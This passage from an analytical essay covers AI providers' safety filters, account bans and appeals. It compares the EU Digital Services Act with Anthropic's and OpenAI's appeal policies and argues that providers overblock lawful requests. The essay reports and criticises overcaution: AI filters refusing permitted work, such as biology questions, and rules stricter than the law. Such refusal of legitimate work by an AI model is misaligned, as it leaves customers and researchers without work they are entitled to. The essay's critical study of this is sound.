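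They also note that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when one algorithm makes every decision, and this advantage of monoculture does apply to filters. A regulator could send one filter a thousand harmless questions from toxicologists instead of testing the filters of a thousand apps. But the toxicologists benefit only if someone runs the test and the provider has to act on the result.

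### Notice, reasons and appeal

People who are wrongly blocked need to know what happened and why. They also need someone who can reverse the decision, and an answer before the delay has done most of the harm.

Account bans are the most serious kind of block. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded. In the previous six months, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, so about 3% of appeals succeeded.

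We can't calculate the share of wrongful bans from these figures, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans in the first half of 2026. Some people with a good case probably didn't appeal, and many fraudsters had no grounds to. The figures also leave out how long the appeals took, which may matter more to a business than its chance of winning.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for how online platforms such as social networks must treat users whose posts or accounts they restrict. The table compares the Act's final text, published by the Council of the EU, with Anthropic's help page on warnings and appeals, OpenAI's help page on deactivated accounts and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

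| | Anthropic | OpenAI | DSA rules for online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | Warns users whose prompts seem to break its policy | "May" notify the user and give reasons | Must give specific reasons no later than when the restriction begins |
| Appeal | A form for banned users and a review button for paused organisations | A form or email, after which OpenAI "may" reassess | Free complaints for at least six months |
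| Time to correction | No deadline, and a warning that replies are slow | "As promptly as possible" | Prompt internal review, then normally up to 90 days at an outside body |
| Who decides | Anthropic's own Safeguards team | OpenAI's own team | Qualified staff, not automation alone, then an independent body or a court |

Both companies offer a way to appeal, but neither commits to a deadline or an outside review on these pages. OpenAI's use of "may" also leaves it free to give no reasons.

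Some customers have complained about this. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer in Kazakhstan wrote that OpenAI closed their account on March 30, 2026, without naming a violation, and rejected an appeal within a day. This is only the developer's side. According to a reply to another complaint, *Account Deactivated*, a known fault had caused some wrongful deactivations and had since been fixed, so a single fault had apparently shut out several customers at once.

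The DSA probably would not help that developer, even in Europe. Its appeal rules apply to online platforms, and providers do not treat their APIs as covered. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, customised versions of ChatGPT, a video generator and the developer forum, but not the API. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only parts of the Claude.ai app. If a provider suspends the account behind a clinic's chatbot, the clinic will probably have to rely on its contract.

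Rights under the DSA also have limits in practice. The outside bodies can't impose a binding decision, although the platform must pay the fees if it loses. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025 and issued about 1,500 decisions, according to The Sun (Malaysia). The centre complained that YouTube was denying users meaningful access to the system. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists the social networks that several of the bodies cover, but no AI services.

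A good procedure for API customers would differ from one for social-media users. A suspended deployer can lose its whole product, so the provider should warn it first unless the danger is immediate. Someone who can restore the account should also review the case quickly. Warnings should identify the problem. Anthropic says it bases warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account, so a company with 100,000 users may have to work out which of them caused the warning.

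A filter may make thousands of mistakes a day, so holding a hearing for each blocked request is impractical. A more useful rule would let a vaccine company submit a batch of wrongly blocked questions and require the provider to correct the filter, or explain why it won't, by a set date. Anthropic took about two months to narrow Fable 5's block on biology, which is a long time for a laboratory in the middle of a project.

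An attacker can use detailed reasons to get around the filter, so a provider could give the customer a general reason and let an independent reviewer see the details.

### A private rule stricter than the law

Even a filter that works exactly as intended may block lawful requests. The argument that this gives private companies too much power has five steps:

1. A provider fears lawsuits, bad publicity or new legislation over harmful answers.
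2. It therefore forbids more than the law does, since refusing a lawful request costs it little.
3. Its software enforces the rule immediately, so nobody can break the rule and defend the decision afterwards.
4. Other leading providers have the same fears and adopt similar rules, which leaves customers few alternatives.
5. No court reviews the rule, because the customer accepted the provider's terms and, in the United States, the constitutional right to free speech restricts the government and not private companies.

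Many people may then have to follow a rule that no legislature passed. Lawful games were removed from Steam and itch.io in much the same way.

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, calls one version of the second step collateral censorship. It occurs when the government makes one private party liable for another's speech, and the liable party blocks too much to protect itself. Suppose an answer earns a provider one cent and is worth 50 cents to the customer, but has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing $1 million of harm that the provider must pay for. The expected cost of the harm is ten cents, which is less than the answer's benefits. But the provider would lose nine cents on average by answering, so it refuses.

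Legislators can reduce this kind of overblocking by narrowing the liability, though injured people may then receive less compensation. Narrower liability does little if the provider blocks mainly to protect its brand. Competition or a legal duty to treat customers fairly is then more likely to help.

The third step draws on Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, who argued in a 1999 book that software code regulates people much as laws, social norms and prices do. A driver rushing someone to hospital can break a speed limit and explain why to a judge, but a speed bump slows every car. A filter that blocks all questions about a toxin works like the speed bump. A trained model is more flexible because a user can explain why they need the answer, but it usually can't check the explanation.

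### Switching providers and public rules

Critics of this argument reply that deployers can switch providers, and for most ordinary work they can. Some alternatives, such as the Chinese model GLM-5.2, are less strict. But switching takes time because a deployer has to retest its product, and a drug company that needs the most capable model may have only a few choices. We also don't know how often the leading providers refuse the same lawful requests, since the studies of shared errors measured wrong answers, not refusals.

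The ability to switch also helps attackers avoid safeguards. A safeguard works best when nobody can avoid it, but customers then have the greatest need for a way to challenge its mistakes. Strict rules are therefore easier to defend for weapon instructions, which few people lawfully need, than for fiction.

Another reply is that public rules can bind the shared layer. The DSA requires covered services to consider users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, when they enforce their terms. Services above a certain size must also publish information about the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. If a similar publication rule applied to model APIs, customers could compare how often providers block legitimate requests.

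The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on August 31, 2026, that ChatGPT was a "Very Large Online Search Engine". OpenAI must therefore meet extra duties by January 2027, such as assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights and to minors. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that its services were well below the threshold.

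It is still unclear how far these duties reach beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search, but they think the ordinary chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The designation also lets approved researchers request data from OpenAI, which could give outsiders better evidence about its mistakes, but it does not give API customers a right of appeal.

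Public rules can also make overblocking worse. A government that cannot ban some lawful requests through legislation may get the same result by pressing a provider to refuse them. To prevent this, the law would have to limit what officials can ask of providers as well as what providers can do to customers.

### Local knowledge, experiments and judgement

When a provider takes over a safeguard, decisions may no longer reflect what the deployer knows. Wang considers the objection that businesses vary in skill, so a provider's uniform rules would leave fewer of them poorly protected. Wang replies that the same rule can't determine whether a bank's transfer and a hospital's disclosure each have the right approval, and suggests that deployers add their own rules to a minimum set by the provider. The suggestion is sensible, but Wang supports it with constructed scenarios and does not measure whether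 businesses that add their own rules have fewer accidents.

A single safeguard can also reduce experimentation. Hedden and Raghavan argue that using one hiring algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidates, while using several makes employers more likely to try candidates they know less about. The same may be true of safeguards. PIRG could learn from its tests of AI toys partly because it could compare toymakers' different design choices, which would have been impossible if they had all used one standard design.

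A provider can recover some of this variety by testing different filters on different parts of its traffic. Hedden and Raghavan also show that a combination of many algorithms can do at least as well as the same algorithms used separately, though they doubt that building one is practical. In either case, the provider chooses what to try, and it is unlikely to think of a safeguard that depends on how a particular school supervises its pupils.

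Deployers may also lose the ability to judge risks themselves. This differs from complacency, because they might want to do the work but no longer know how. Suppose a counselling app has relied on its provider's crisis detector for three years, and the provider then discontinues the detector. The app's staff may never have written a test conversation about self-harm, so they would struggle to choose a replacement or notice if it was worse.

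This loss of skill is plausible but not yet measured. It may matter little for a two-person company that never had the skill and gains a better safeguard than it could have built. A company that wants to keep its own judgement could have its staff regularly review a sample of test conversations before seeing how the provider's detector classified them. This would give them practice, and they might find mistakes to report to the provider.
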